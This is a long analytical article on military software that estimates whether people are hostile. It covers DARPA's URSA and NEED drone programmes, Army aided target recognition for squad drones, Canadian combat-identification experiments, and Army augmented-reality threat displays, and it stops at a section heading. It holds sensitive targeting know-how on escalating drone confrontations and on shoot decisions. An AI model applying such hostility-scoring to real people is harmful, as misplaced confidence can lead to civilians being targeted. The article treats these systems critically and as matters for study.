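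The meaning of the label also changes during this process. The analyst is supposed to establish whether Christo poses an imminent threat, but the score estimates only whether he belongs to the opposing army. Once the analyst confirms the label, Christo is treated as an active member engaged in threatening activity and therefore a valid target. Commanders quickly approve the report and send a surveillance drone. Its software picks out four people loading boxes into trucks at the community centre and classifies them as military-aged males from their size and the way they walk. The analyst concludes that the boxes are probably connected with recent attacks, and an urgent recommendation to strike follows. Christo's score has contributed to the targeting of these four people, but nobody in the scene has estimated how likely they are to be hostile.

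## DARPA's URSA programme and the Army's squad drones

The drone in the 59 percent story only watches the three men, but at about the time the story appeared, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was paying for drones that would speak to people, startle them and judge them partly by how they reacted. The programme was called Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy, and its official page, *URSA*, gives the aim as detecting and positively identifying hostile forces in cities before US troops came into contact with them. Without such a system, soldiers have to look for threats on foot, which is slow and dangerous.

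### A checkpoint in the open street

DARPA's 2018 call for proposals included an example, reproduced in Route Fifty's *Surveillance that spots suspicious behavior* (2018). A fixed sensor near an overseas base detects someone walking towards the base, away from the usual footpaths. A drone with a loudspeaker delivers a warning, and the person runs into a building. Someone then leaves by a door at the other end. The software identifies him as the same person and sends a second drone, which detects him heading for a restricted area again. It sets off a non-lethal flash-bang at a safe distance to get his attention and gives a sterner warning. A third drone flies in front of him and shines an eye-safe laser dot on him, but he keeps walking in the same direction at the same pace. The software then alerts the human supervisor and summarises its observations, the drones' actions and his responses.

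In the Nextgov/FCW interview *Can battlefield drones spot threats to troops?* (2019), Lieutenant Colonel Philip Root, the programme's manager, compared URSA to a military checkpoint where a van is approaching at 55 miles an hour. Soldiers have about 15 seconds to decide whether it is full of explosives or children, and it looks the same from outside. So they put out a stop sign, then perhaps fire a flare or warning shots, and learn something from the driver's response to each. Root said that failing one test, or even several, does not make the van a target, but at some point the failures add up. He preferred to think of URSA as a way to get civilians out of danger. A drone might tell people that troops were coming and that they should go to the nearest building.

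DARPA wanted algorithms that would accumulate evidence like this over time and from several sources. The public documents give no formula for the update and show no percentage on the supervisor's screen. But in Defense One's *Here's the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project* (2019), Root said the system would act with more autonomy while suspicion was low and bring in a human as it rose. That requires some internal measure of suspicion and a threshold for calling the supervisor, even if the supervisor never sees either.

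According to DARPA, humans would make the final decision on whether to escalate or reduce the response to a perceived threat. It is less clear how much they would control before that. Root said the autonomous system would never send messages or play sounds on its own. In the 2018 example, however, the supervisor receives an alert only after three drones have confronted the man and one has set off a flash-bang. The example does not show whether the supervisor approved each of those steps.

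### When a reaction is evidence of hostility

A reaction is evidence only if hostile and harmless people react differently. If fighters and shoppers run from a loudspeaker equally often, running isn't evidence of hostility, however suspicious it looks. If harmless people run more often, running should lower the estimated probability that someone is hostile. Root gave a possible example from real interrogations, where he said angry suspects are often the innocent ones, because they are furious at being caught up in the matter. Someone who throws a rock at a drone may likewise be angry but harmless.

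The man in DARPA's example ran into a building after the first warning. DARPA did not give the wording of that warning, but if it was like the one Root suggested a year later, the man was obeying it. Root was inconsistent about people who stay outside. He said that once civilians had been given every chance to leave, "Anyone left would then have hostile intent". A moment later he said that someone who stayed might have a very good reason and might not be hostile. They might be deaf, or the street might be too noisy for them to hear the warning.

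Repeating the warning helps less than one might expect. Suppose that 1 percent of the people on a street are hostile, and that hostile people ignore any given warning 80 percent of the time and harmless people 20 percent. One ignored warning then multiplies the odds of hostility by four. Software that treats each warning as an independent test will multiply by four again every time. But a harmless person may ignore all the warnings for a single reason. Say a tenth of harmless people are deaf or don't know the language, and so ignore every warning, while the rest ignore each one about one time in nine. Harmless people as a whole still ignore a first warning 20 percent of the time, but the later results are very different:

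| Warnings ignored | Chance of hostility if every warning is an independent test | Chance of hostility if a tenth of harmless people cannot understand any warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 percent | 3.9 percent |
| 2 | 13.9 percent | 5.5 percent |
| 3 | 39.3 percent | 4.9 percent |

After a person ignores three warnings, the software puts the chance that they are hostile at 39 percent, when it is really about 5 percent. Ignoring the third warning slightly lowers the true chance. By then, nearly all the harmless people still ignoring the drone can't understand it, so they ignore the third warning too, whereas a fifth of the remaining hostile people respond to it.

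Root proposed changing the method, for example by putting a laser dot on the ground to confirm that the person could see it. This would help with a deaf person, but not with someone who doesn't know what the dot means or is too frightened to respond sensibly.

The inference can also fail badly at checkpoints. The Sociable's *Pentagon wants autonomous surveillance vehicles that can distinguish friend from foe* quotes a US military report, published by WikiLeaks, on a shooting at Hurricane Point in Iraq in June 2005. A vehicle carrying 11 civilians, including members of one family, ignored hand signals and then warning shots, and accelerated. The soldiers fired at the grille and then at the driver, killing seven of the civilians, two of them children. The vehicle had failed every test by Root's logic, although nobody in it was an attacker.

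Hostile people can also learn what the drone is looking for. A fighter who knows that disobedience raises suspicion can turn north when told to and come back by another street. If enough fighters do this, obedience will no longer lower suspicion, and most of the people who still fail the test will be those who did not understand it.

In October 2020 DARPA invited proposals for gentler tests, under the name Non-Escalatory Engagement to reduce Dimensionality (NEED). In the notice, reproduced in Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks NEED proposals*, DARPA conceded that threats in cities are too rare for software to pick out accurately just by watching. It called human judgement the most reliable method available, despite people's biases and imperfect memories. URSA's own example had begun with a loudspeaker, but in another passage, quoted by The Sociable, DARPA warned that even an "audio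 hail" is escalatory, because it changes local people's behaviour for the worse and makes false positives more likely.

Route Fifty (2020) describes a more promising test from the NEED programme. A person sitting near a military installation may be watching it or waiting for a bus, so an autonomous vehicle parks where it blocks their view. Moving to regain the view suggests surveillance, whereas a passenger would probably stay put. The test doesn't depend on a shared language or on obedience, and the two kinds of people have different reasons to move. But a passenger may also move to see whether the bus is coming or to get away from the vehicle. Researchers would have to measure how often that happens before the movement could justify any particular change in the estimated probability of hostility.

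### Ethical advice and field tests

DARPA brought in ethical and legal advisers before it signed contracts with the companies that would build URSA, which Root called a first for such a programme. A panel of lawyers, ethicists, philosophers and other academics met every quarter and gave written guidance. One adviser, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Defense One that he distinguished between machines that present facts and machines that make judgements. He was less comfortable with machines making judgements, such as whether someone is a combatant, which he said they were not very good at. A hostility label would be a judgement, while the summary in DARPA's example mostly presents facts, such as the man's gait and direction.

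Another group of advisers, at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, tried to turn legal rules into design requirements. In *Day Zero Ethics for Military AI*, two of its members, Daniels and Williams (2020), stress that URSA was not a weapons system. They write that the law requires forces to treat unknown people as civilians, so a system unsure about someone's status would have to check with a human before doing anything that might cause that person disproportionate harm. Its designers would have to leave the human enough time to review the case. They also wanted developers to keep a plain-language record of likely failures and gaps in the research.

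This requirement protects people only when the software's output reflects its uncertainty. In the example of the three warnings, if the software wrongly treats them as independent, its confidence rises with each one. Daniels and Williams acknowledge that too little research existed on how reliably AI recognises some kinds of human behaviour, and that descriptions of the places where such systems would work often depend on anecdotes from combat. Root likewise said there was little data on how people respond to drones that confront them, and that he was "not convinced that it's going to work". He also worried that the drones might terrorise the population, so he wanted them to approach only people who had already aroused some suspicion, which in DARPA's example required only walking off the usual footpath.

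The advisers also had to consider how much harm each kind of approach might do, since a warning shot is more dangerous than a spoken message. Root said nobody had put a scale of these harms into practice, but the contractors "just want a number". Software that chooses between a loudspeaker and a flash-bang needs some way to compare them, and whoever sets the values decides how much harm it may risk to learn more about a stranger.

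Root planned for the first phase to last 18 months and for about two teams to continue. Nextgov/FCW named four contractors with combined contracts of $22.6 million: Draper Laboratory, Scientific Systems, SRI International and Soar Technology. According to Kitware, a computer-vision company that worked under Soar Technology, three teams took part in the first phase and only Soar Technology's went on to the second. Kitware's job was to detect people, recognise them again on another camera and identify what they were doing in video from fixed cameras, drones and ground robots. The team planned field tests from 2020 to spring 2022.

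For one field test, Ravenswood Solutions, a contractor that runs military exercises, hired 150 role players to act as "hostiles and non-hostiles" and react to the system's prompts. The organisers knew who was hostile, which is almost impossible to establish in war. DARPA could therefore measure sensitivity, the share of hostile people the system identifies, and specificity, the share of harmless people it correctly clears, and compare both with the results of an unaided human.

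Role players act out the scenario writers' idea of hostile behaviour, and those playing harmless people have no reason to fear that the soldiers will shoot. The reactions that matter most for false alarms, such as panic and confusion, are probably the hardest to stage. Even with excellent scores, a soldier would not know how likely a flagged person was to be hostile, because that also depends on the base rate of hostile people among those observed.

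DARPA does not appear to have published any results from URSA. *Taking a deeper dive into ELSI implications of new technologies and capabilities*, DARPA's May 2024 notes to a podcast episode on ethics, said that URSA had "aimed to" improve the detection of hostile intent, while it called another programme in the same list "current". The field tests were due to end in 2022, so URSA probably finished around then. There is no public information on how accurate the system was or whether any part of it went into use.

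### Target recognition for the squad

The Army has a more modest project, closer to the fictional soldier's pocket-sized drone. Since 2019 its C5ISR Center, which researches sensors and command systems, has worked with DARPA on aided target recognition (AiTR) for small drones meant for squads, the Army's smallest units. Lafontaine (2025), in *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*, explains that soldiers now have to steer the drone and watch its video for long periods. With the Smart Search function, the drone searches an area by itself, detects targets, and can track and follow those with high priority.

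Soldiers tried the system in 2025 at Project Convergence Capstone 5, a large Army experiment at Fort Irwin, California. Forward observers, who find targets for artillery and other weapons, used it to search for potential threats beyond their line of sight. Mathew Wilson, who leads the programme, said the drone took off, flew to the area, searched it and sent back "detected targets" without further human involvement. The detections appeared on the Android Tactical Assault Kit, a map application that soldiers already use on the Army's Nett Warrior device. Soldiers could also control the search from the application.

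Sergeant Brian Ward, a squad leader who took part, called it "a game changer". He said that the more targets it could detect the better, "especially if you can choose which one to nominate and call for engagement". Nominating a target means putting it forward for attack. Ward wanted to choose among several detections, whereas the fictional soldier receives one alert and decides how to respond.

Lafontaine's account mentions detected targets and potential threats, but no probability of hostility. The word "target" may therefore serve as a hostility label. If the software detects a person and the map shows a target, a squad leader could easily assume that the software has judged the person to be an enemy. A percentage might at least have prompted some doubt. Lafontaine doesn't explain how the software assigns high priority, or whether the map marks people differently from vehicles.

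Ward wants more detections, but a more sensitive detector will usually produce more false alarms and leave the squad leader less time to examine each detection before nominating it. Lafontaine, who writes for the center's public affairs office, gives no figures for false alarms or misses, so the trial shows that soldiers liked the system but not how accurate it was.

The Army had not fielded the technology as of August 2025, and public accounts don't make clear whether squads have received it since. In January 2026 the C5ISR Center was working on a compact telescope for small drones. The U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research enables Soldiers to 'see' farther through advanced UAS optics* says the telescope gives much sharper images at long range when combined with target recognition. Sharper images should help the software find small, distant objects, but they can't show which side an armed person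 is on.

In August 2026 DARPA invited proposals for *Semantically-Aware ISR*, a separate small-drone project that comes closer to judging behaviour. The software would send only the important parts of a drone's video when the radio link is weak. An operator could ask in ordinary words for signs of "hostile staging along a ridgeline", and the software might respond to someone loitering or a crowd dispersing unusually fast. Each transmission would include a confidence, a separate measure of uncertainty and the reason for sending it.

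That is more information than a percentage alone, and the separate uncertainty measure could help an operator tell a well-supported estimate from a guess. But the confidence seems to concern whether the video contains what the operator asked for, not whether anyone in it is hostile. For example, software could correctly report with 95 percent confidence that a man is loitering when he is only waiting for his brother. DARPA's main performance target has the same limit. It requires operators to do their task at least 85 percent as well as they would with the full video, and they could meet it even if the full video misled them about who was hostile.

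DARPA excludes weapon release, lethal engagement and the identification of named people from the project. It also lists one of the later military uses as "sensor-to-shooter support", or passing information from sensors to those who fire weapons. The deadline for proposals was 23 September 2026 and the main development period lasts 18 months, so a finished prototype is unlikely before spring 2028.

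## Canadian experiments on identification aids for infantry

Defence Research and Development Canada (DRDC), the country's military research agency, has published experiments on a much simpler aid than URSA's drones. To reduce friendly fire among infantry, it began funding studies in 2006 of how people decide whom to shoot when a device helps them with combat identification. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises the project, which spent about 385,000 Canadian dollars over three years. Researchers at DRDC's Toronto centre and the University of Toronto ran the experiments on aids and published reports until 2011.

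### What "unknown" means

A unit on the soldier's rifle sends out a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet decodes it and replies. A reply identifies a friend. Without a reply, the device can report only "unknown", because the person may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder. The soldier then has to judge how likely the person is to be hostile.

Suppose a soldier queries 100 enemies and 100 friends, and the transponders of 25 friends fail. The device recognises 75 friends and returns "unknown" for the other 125 people. Since 100 of those are enemies, an unknown person is 80 percent likely to be hostile. If 50 transponders fail, the figure falls to 67 percent. A display that shows soldiers how reliably "unknown" indicates an enemy is therefore a hostility label, even though the device can recognise only friends.

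If 300 civilians without transponders are added to the 80 percent example, the device returns "unknown" for 425 people, of whom 24 percent are hostile. Before any query, 20 percent of everyone present was hostile, so the soldier has learned very little. Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, likewise warn that such devices are less useful where enemies and neutral people are close together. Greg Jamieson, who led the University of Toronto team, argued in Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* that better identification tools are in civilians' interest too. That is plausible for a tool that can recognise civilians, but a transponder query returns "unknown" for both civilians and enemies.

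### Sensitivity and response bias

A soldier who shoots more enemies with an aid than without it may have become better at recognising them, or may simply have started shooting at more people. The Canadian researchers separated these effects with signal detection theory, a statistical method that uses two rates. The hit rate $H$ is the share of enemies the soldier shoots, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of friends the soldier shoots. Sensitivity, written $d'$, measures how well the soldier tells enemy from friend, and response bias, written $c$, measures readiness to shoot:

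$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The function $z$ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes 1 and 16 percent becomes −1. A $d'$ of zero means that the soldier cannot tell the two sides apart at all. A negative $c$ means a readiness to shoot and a positive one a reluctance. (Bryant and Smith print the same formula for $c$ but report readiness to shoot as positive, the reverse of what it gives.)

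| | Enemies shot | Friends shot | Sensitivity $d'$ | Response bias $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier A | 84 percent | 16 percent | 2 | 0 |
| Soldier B | 93 percent | 31 percent | 2 | −0.5 |

Soldier B shoots more enemies than soldier A but is no better at recognising them. B fires on less evidence, and so also shoots about twice as many friends as A does.

Whether B is too ready to shoot depends on how common enemies are and how bad each mistake is. Let $p$ be the probability that a person is hostile before the soldier takes appearance into account, with $C_{FA}$ and $C_M$ again the costs of a false alarm and a miss. The best rule is to shoot only if what the soldier sees is at least $\beta^*$ times as likely for an enemy as for a friend, where

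$$\beta^* = \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{C_{FA}}{C_M} \qquad c^* = \frac{\ln \beta^*}{d'}$$

and $c^*$ is the optimal response bias. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives the version for equal costs, in which the second fraction is 1. For soldiers with a sensitivity of 2, the formulas give these values:

| Situation | Chance of hostility before looking | Optimal $c$ if both mistakes are equally bad | Optimal $c$ if a false alarm is nine times as bad |
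|---|---|---|---|
| No aid, half of the people are enemies | 50 percent | 0 | 1.10 |
| "Unknown", half of friends' transponders fail | 67 percent | −0.35 | 0.75 |
| "Unknown", a quarter of friends' transponders fail | 80 percent | −0.69 | 0.41 |

Suppose soldier B has a bias of −0.5 towards people the device calls "unknown", and both kinds of error are equally bad. B relies too much on the label if it is 67 percent likely to mean an enemy, and too little if it is 80 percent likely to, even though B behaves the same way with both aids.

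If shooting a friend is nine times as bad as missing an enemy, B is much too ready to shoot in both cases. Of the 125 unknown people in the 80 percent example, B would shoot about 8 of the 25 friends and miss about 7 of the 100 enemies. At the optimal bias of 0.41, a soldier would shoot 2 friends and miss about 28 enemies. Commanders who want fewer friendly-fire deaths have to accept many more misses, unless they can improve sensitivity.

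Researchers can calculate an optimal bias because they decide how many enemies appear and how to score each mistake. A soldier on patrol does not know precisely the share of enemies or how often the transponders fail, so nobody could say afterwards exactly how much the soldier should have relied on the device.

### Telling users how reliable the aid is

Bryant uses "misuse" for relying on automation inappropriately, usually too much, and "disuse" for under-using or rejecting it. Both terms describe a mismatch between a person's reliance and the aid's quality, so always following an aid may be sensible if the aid is good and misuse if it is bad. An earlier US experiment by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues used aids that were 90, 75 or 60 percent reliable. Someone who is right 75 percent of the time unaided would do worse by always following the 60 percent aid, but much better by always following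 the 90 percent one. Even the 60 percent aid is useful if it is equally accurate for enemies and friends. A soldier should then rely on it when a figure is too blurred to judge, but not when the uniform is clearly visible.

Users need to know how reliable an aid is to rely on it appropriately. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested whether telling them helps. Twenty-four people did a simulated identification task without an aid and with aids of differing reliability. The researchers told half of them how reliable each aid was, and measured reliance by how much each person's response bias changed with the aid. The informed participants adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately to the aid's reliability than the others did. According to Bryant, participants had difficulty estimating the reliability themselves.

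This is the project's best evidence for showing soldiers a probability, because people can use one, at least roughly, when it is correct. But the researchers knew the true reliability because they had programmed it. An army would have to estimate how often its transponders fail in rain, dust and crowded streets, and how many enemies and civilians are present. If the estimate were wrong, soldiers who had been told it might follow it more closely than those who had not, and do worse as a result.

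The Canadian aid also has an advantage over software that labels people from camera footage. A transponder's failure is usually unrelated to its owner's clothes or rifle, so a soldier can treat the device's reading and the person's appearance as separate evidence. That isn't true of the 59 percent label, which already reflects the men's appearance. Wang and colleagues' result therefore may not carry over to such labels, even if the labels' percentages are accurate.

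The experiment also measured trust. Participants tended to trust aids that they believed were accurate and to rely on aids that they trusted, but their beliefs about accuracy did not correlate strongly with their reliance. Bryant suggests that these beliefs affect reliance through trust. That may be right, but a study of 24 people can easily miss a moderate correlation, so the lack of a strong one is weak evidence for this explanation.

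A second Toronto experiment examined whether differences between the simulated aids and real prototypes would matter. The team varied how the user activated the aid and how it gave its answer. Reliance generally stayed the same, but trust changed. A laboratory copy with a slightly different button or light may therefore produce a different level of trust from the device that soldiers eventually carry.

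The team also wanted a manually activated aid to confirm that the user had activated it. In Bryant and Smith's simulation, a light on the rifle turned blue for a friend and otherwise stayed dark. A soldier who pressed the button on such a device too lightly would see no light and could conclude that the person was not a friend, even though the device had sent no query.

### How to show the reliability

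Once researchers knew that reliability information could help, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson compared ways to present it, in work published in full in 2011. They compared a graphic that degraded and dimmed as reliability fell with a continuous display that showed reliability as a proportion. They also compared integrated displays, which combined reliability and identification, with displays that showed the two separately.

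Bryant reports that sensitivity was higher with the degrading graphic and that reliance was more appropriate with an integrated display, but he does not give the size of either effect. The advantage of integration makes sense. If "unknown" appears in one place and its reliability in another, a soldier in a hurry can act on the label without checking the reliability, which is harder to do with an integrated display.

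The degrading graphic's advantage is more surprising, because the graphic gives less exact information. A user can see that a faded symbol is less reliable than a sharp one, but can hardly tell 67 percent from 80. A proportion display makes that distinction easier, but soldiers with a second or two to decide are unlikely to calculate with it. The graphic may have helped because people understood it at a glance and could keep looking at the target, though the summary reports no test of this explanation. Designers would have to make sure soldiers didn't mistake a faded symbol for a dirty screen or a low battery.

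These results suggest placing the uncertainty inside the hostility label rather than in a corner of the screen. They don't show whether a percentage works better than a graphic, because both displays in the experiment were graphics and neither was compared with a plain number such as "80%".

### Expecting an enemy

What people read before a patrol can also affect their decisions. Famewo, Zobarich and Bruyn Martin (2008) put 28 Canadian reservists in a simulated village built with a modified version of the computer game Unreal Tournament. The reservists patrolled on foot, met figures who could be friendly, neutral or hostile, and decided whether to engage them. Before each of four blocks of 12 encounters, they read a short description, which sometimes mentioned a general threat. The researchers also varied how many signs of hostility a figure showed and how noticeable those signs were.

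The reservists reported more hostile figures when they expected a threat. Their hit rate did not rise significantly, but they made marginally more false alarms. Stronger visual evidence did improve their hit rate, and it made them more confident. The warning seems to have made the reservists more inclined to see enemies without helping them find the real ones, although a marginal effect from 28 people needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

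Some shift after a warning is reasonable. If good intelligence indicates that more enemies are around, the base rate is higher and a soldier should need less evidence to conclude that someone is hostile. But the warning may be wrong, or soldiers may react to it more strongly than is justified. A hostility label that appears before the soldier sees the person may carry the same risks.

In the project's model of how soldiers identify threats, each sign of danger raises a soldier's arousal, each reassuring sign lowers it, and the soldier treats the person as a threat once arousal crosses a threshold. In Bryant's example, an AK-47 is a sign of danger, but recognising its owner as an Afghan policeman is reassuring. Fear and fatigue can move the threshold, so two soldiers who see the same things may decide differently. The reservists' results generally supported the model, but it does not specify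 how people combine the signs, and Bryant concludes that different people use different methods.

In *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, Bryant and Smith (2009) examined how unreliable identifying features affect decisions to shoot. Participants shot more friends when friends could have a conspicuous feature that normally marked an enemy. When the features that identified enemies became uncertain, participants missed more enemies but did not shoot more friends. The first situation is common in coalitions, where allied troops carry unfamiliar equipment.

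### Position data ten seconds out of date

In a 2011 report, Bryant and Smith compared the rifle-mounted device with a tracker, a handheld map that shows friendly soldiers as blue dots. They ran two experiments, each with 24 adults recruited from DRDC's staff, its research students and local universities. Participants guarded a checkpoint in the same game-based simulation. Figures walked into view one at a time, and participants had to shoot enemies and spare friends. They could tell the two apart by weapon, uniform, gait and whether the rifle was aimed.

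In the first experiment, every participant did the task with no aid, with the rifle device and with the tracker. Both aids were working, and both significantly raised the hit rate (enemies shot) and lowered the false-alarm rate (friends shot). Neither aid was significantly better than the other on these measures, but the tracker made participants more willing to shoot than the rifle device did.

In the second experiment, the tracker's dots lagged ten seconds behind the friendly soldiers. Participants used the tracker without the delay, then with the delay but no warning, then with the delay after a warning, and finally without the delay again. The false-alarm rate rose sharply in both delayed blocks and returned to its earlier level in the final block. The hit rate stayed above 90 percent throughout. Bryant and Smith conclude that the delay dramatically reduced the tracker's effectiveness,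 whether or not users knew about it.

The likely reason is that participants treated an empty spot on the map as evidence of an enemy. A soldier walks about 14 metres in ten seconds, so a friend could be in plain view while the map showed his dot well behind him. This resembles the problem with "unknown" because in both cases the aid identifies friends and the user infers hostility from a missing signal.

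Ten seconds is also a short delay for real equipment. Bryant and Smith chose it partly because earlier military exercises had treated ten seconds as a target for timely updates, and they note that existing trackers typically lagged by several minutes. At walking pace, a two-minute delay would leave a dot about 170 metres out of place.

The warning didn't help, although telling people an aid's reliability did help in Wang and colleagues' experiment. One explanation is that users could judge from the reliability figure how much weight to give the aid's answer. Users who know that the map is ten seconds late still don't know where each friendly soldier has gone since. They would have to remember each dot's movement and work out its present position while watching for enemies. A better display might fade old dots, draw a circle around the area a soldier could have reached, or remove a dot once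 it was too old to be useful.

The evidence on warnings is limited because the warned block always came immediately after the unwarned one, and participants may have carried over habits. The experiment also had no block without a tracker, so it cannot show whether a late map is worse than no map. Overall sensitivity did not change significantly, which makes it hard to tell how much of the decline in performance came from poorer discrimination and how much from a greater readiness to shoot.

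### From students to soldiers

Most participants in the tracker experiments were probably not soldiers, and nobody in the simulation could die. Fear could make a real soldier hold fire to protect friends or shoot first to survive. In pilot studies, participants were so anxious to avoid friendly fire that the researchers considered them overly cautious. The researchers therefore told later participants that enemies were planning to attack an orphanage and that stopping them was crucial. Those instructions may have influenced the response bias that the experiments were meant to measure.

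The task was also simpler than a patrol. Participants stayed in one place and never saw two figures at once. For every enemy who took a given path, a friend took the same path in another trial, so about half the figures were hostile. This balance made the experiment fair, but a real street would have civilians and usually far fewer enemies. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the direction of an effect, such as more false alarms with late data, than for how often soldiers would make such mistakes.

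DRDC planned to test its findings in the field. The team considered Bold Quest Plus, a July 2008 exercise in Florida, but it offered no way to measure decisions directly, and the forward air controllers, who make key identification decisions, were helping to run it. The organisers of most exercises were also reluctant to change their training plans for an experiment, so DRDC cancelled the test. Bryant warned that armies could not "take it on faith" that an aid would improve soldiers' performance, even if it worked as designed.

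Some tests have used soldiers. In an American live-fire study, *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, 12 military police wore goggles that obscured their vision to different degrees and fired rifles equipped with an identification system that was 100 or 60 percent reliable. Both the goggles and the system's reliability had significant effects. The group was half the size of those in the Canadian tracker experiments. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did, which suggests that student samples may exaggerate how easily an aid misleads military users.

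Later laboratory research supports the finding that people use aids poorly. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes earlier evidence that people adjust their readiness to respond in the direction the aid suggests, but by less than they should. In the example where both kinds of error are equally bad, a soldier should move from a bias of 0 to −0.69 after an "unknown" that is 80 percent likely to mean an enemy, but might move only to −0.3. The problem also occurs with accurate aids and in tasks that aren't frightening. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* examined inefficient use of an aid that was right 93 percent of the time, in a task where people only had to say whether an image had more blue or orange dots.

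Jamieson and Hollands later studied software that highlights people in a soldier's view. In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, 28 soldiers searched for simulated human targets in an immersive virtual environment. The software was more likely to detect one side than the other, so a highlight could help soldiers judge which side a person was on. If such software highlighted 80 percent of enemies and 40 percent of friends, and the two were equally common, a highlighted person would be 67 percent likely to be hostile. The display would show only that the software had detected someone.

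## US Army virtual-reality tests of threat bars and dots

Researchers at the US Army's Soldier Center in Massachusetts tested a display that gives soldiers an estimate of whether a person is hostile, instead of only highlighting people. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) describes a simulated headset that placed a hostility label directly above the person. The label was a bar or a row of dots that filled up as the estimated chance of an enemy rose. Soldiers looked at both the label and the approaching figure and decided whether the figure was a friend or an enemy.

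### Advice on highlighting people

Gabriella Larkin and colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory had already made seven recommendations for such displays in the journal of DSIAC, a Pentagon information centre (2020). Their main recommendation was a graded display instead of one that sorts people into threats and non-threats. If a display turns a person's outline from green to red when the estimated chance of a threat reaches 50 percent, an estimate that wavers between 48 and 52 percent makes the outline flash between the two colours. The flashing draws the soldier's eye to the person the software is least sure about, and away from everyone else. A soldier may also stop watching someone the software first marked as harmless, and miss that person drawing a weapon.

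Larkin and colleagues preferred a soft yellow glow around the person that would brighten gradually as the probability of a threat rose. They advised against a box with a separate percentage because the soldier would have to take in the person, the box and the number, and people can hold only a few things in mind at once. The Canadian experiments also supported displays that combined the identification with its reliability.

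Most of this advice came from general research on vision and attention, including studies of radiologists, and the laboratory still planned to test it on soldiers. The evidence for yellow came from indoor simulators, so nobody knew how well a yellow glow would show in sunlight. The last recommendation was to include the software's mistakes in any test, both missed threats and harmless people marked as threats.

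### A glow that irritated soldiers

Gardony, Okano and colleagues (2022), in *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality*, tested a glow whose brightness did not yet indicate threat. They analysed data from 40 male soldiers who guarded an entry point in a virtual street. A figure in camouflage walked towards the soldier, who had to shoot it or let it pass. In different blocks of trials, the figure had a yellow box around it, a yellow glow or no marking. About ten civilians were in view at any time, and the software wrongly marked three or four of them.

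Neither marking changed how often soldiers mistook a friend for an enemy or the reverse, which is unsurprising because the markings didn't show which side the figure was on. They didn't help soldiers spot the figure sooner either, probably because it always appeared in one of four places. Markings can help when finding someone is hard. *Enhancing Visual Search in Large Naturalistic Environments with Augmented Reality Cueing* (Warden, Dawkins and Johnson, 2025) reports that reliable cues improved people's search of wide outdoor scenes.

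Soldiers reported more frustration with the glow than with no marking, and several said it made their eyes uncomfortable. The researchers had given it a grainy texture to imitate the limited resolution of current headsets, and the grain may have flickered as the figure moved. A smoother glow might not cause these problems, but Gardony, Okano and colleagues suggested keeping the box and showing the uncertainty beside it, which is close to the arrangement that Larkin and colleagues had advised against. The 2024 experiment followed their suggestion, so neither study tested the glow that Larkin and colleagues had proposed, which brightens with the probability of a threat.

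### Countable dots and moving estimates

For the new display, Gardony, Whitig and Okano borrowed two ideas from research on how to communicate probability. The first is frequency framing, which replaces "70 percent" with "7 out of 10" or with a picture of ten items, seven of them filled in. Gardony and colleagues cite evidence that people understand frequencies better than percentages, especially people who are uncomfortable with numbers. For a hostility label, "7 out of 10" should mean that out of ten cases that look like this one to the software, seven would turn out to be enemies. A row of dots doesn't explain that, and an untrained soldier could think seven filled dots show how severe the danger is.

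The second idea is the hypothetical outcome plot, an animation in which each frame shows one possible outcome, drawn at random according to its probability. A plot of tomorrow's rainfall might show a column that jumps to 2 millimetres, then 5, then 3. After a few seconds, the viewer can sense which amounts are likely and how much they vary, without knowing what an error bar is. In earlier experiments by other researchers, viewers estimated likelihood and variation better from these animations than from error bars.

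This kind of movement could also show how good the evidence is, which a plain percentage cannot. If two bars both average 70 percent, the one that stays close to 70 would indicate a firmer estimate than the one that jumps between 40 and 100.

The bar in the experiment ran from "100% friendly" when empty to "100% enemy" when full, and the software updated it ten times a second. The dots showed the same estimate rounded to the nearest 10 percent, so 63 percent would fill six dots, as would the 59 percent in the War on the Rocks story. Rounding also distorts changes in the estimate. Seven dots stay filled when it varies between 66 and 74 percent, but the eighth turns on and off when it moves only between 74 and 76.

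### The task

Thirty-six active-duty soldiers took part. Gardony and colleagues excluded four because of discomfort, very poor performance or incomplete data. They also discarded blocks of trials in which a soldier appeared drowsy, based on data from the headset's eye tracker, which removed three more and left 29. Each soldier used three displays in varying order: a plain box around the figure, the box with the bar above it, and the box with the dots above it.

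A figure appeared 50 or 75 metres away and walked briskly towards the soldier. Only its camouflage showed which side it was on. The researchers had blended a friendly and an enemy pattern in six proportions: 100, 65 and 51 percent friendly, and 51, 65 and 100 percent enemy. These percentages describe the camouflage, not the probability that the figure was an enemy. A figure in the "65 percent enemy" pattern was always an enemy, but its uniform was harder to recognise than the fully enemy one. While judging the figure, the soldier also had to watch the nearby windows for a civilian.

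The software mistakenly put boxes around some civilians, an error that Larkin and colleagues had recommended including. But it never gave a civilian a bar or dots, so the experiment can't show how the soldiers would have treated a civilian whom the software rated a likely enemy.

In the 2022 experiment, soldiers had taken an average of 15.7 seconds to decide, which the researchers considered unrealistically slow. To speed up decisions, the researchers displayed a running score and gave every trial a 0.5 percent chance of ending early, with an enemy figure opening fire or a friendly one vanishing. The average fell to 3.3 seconds.

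### Little change in overall accuracy

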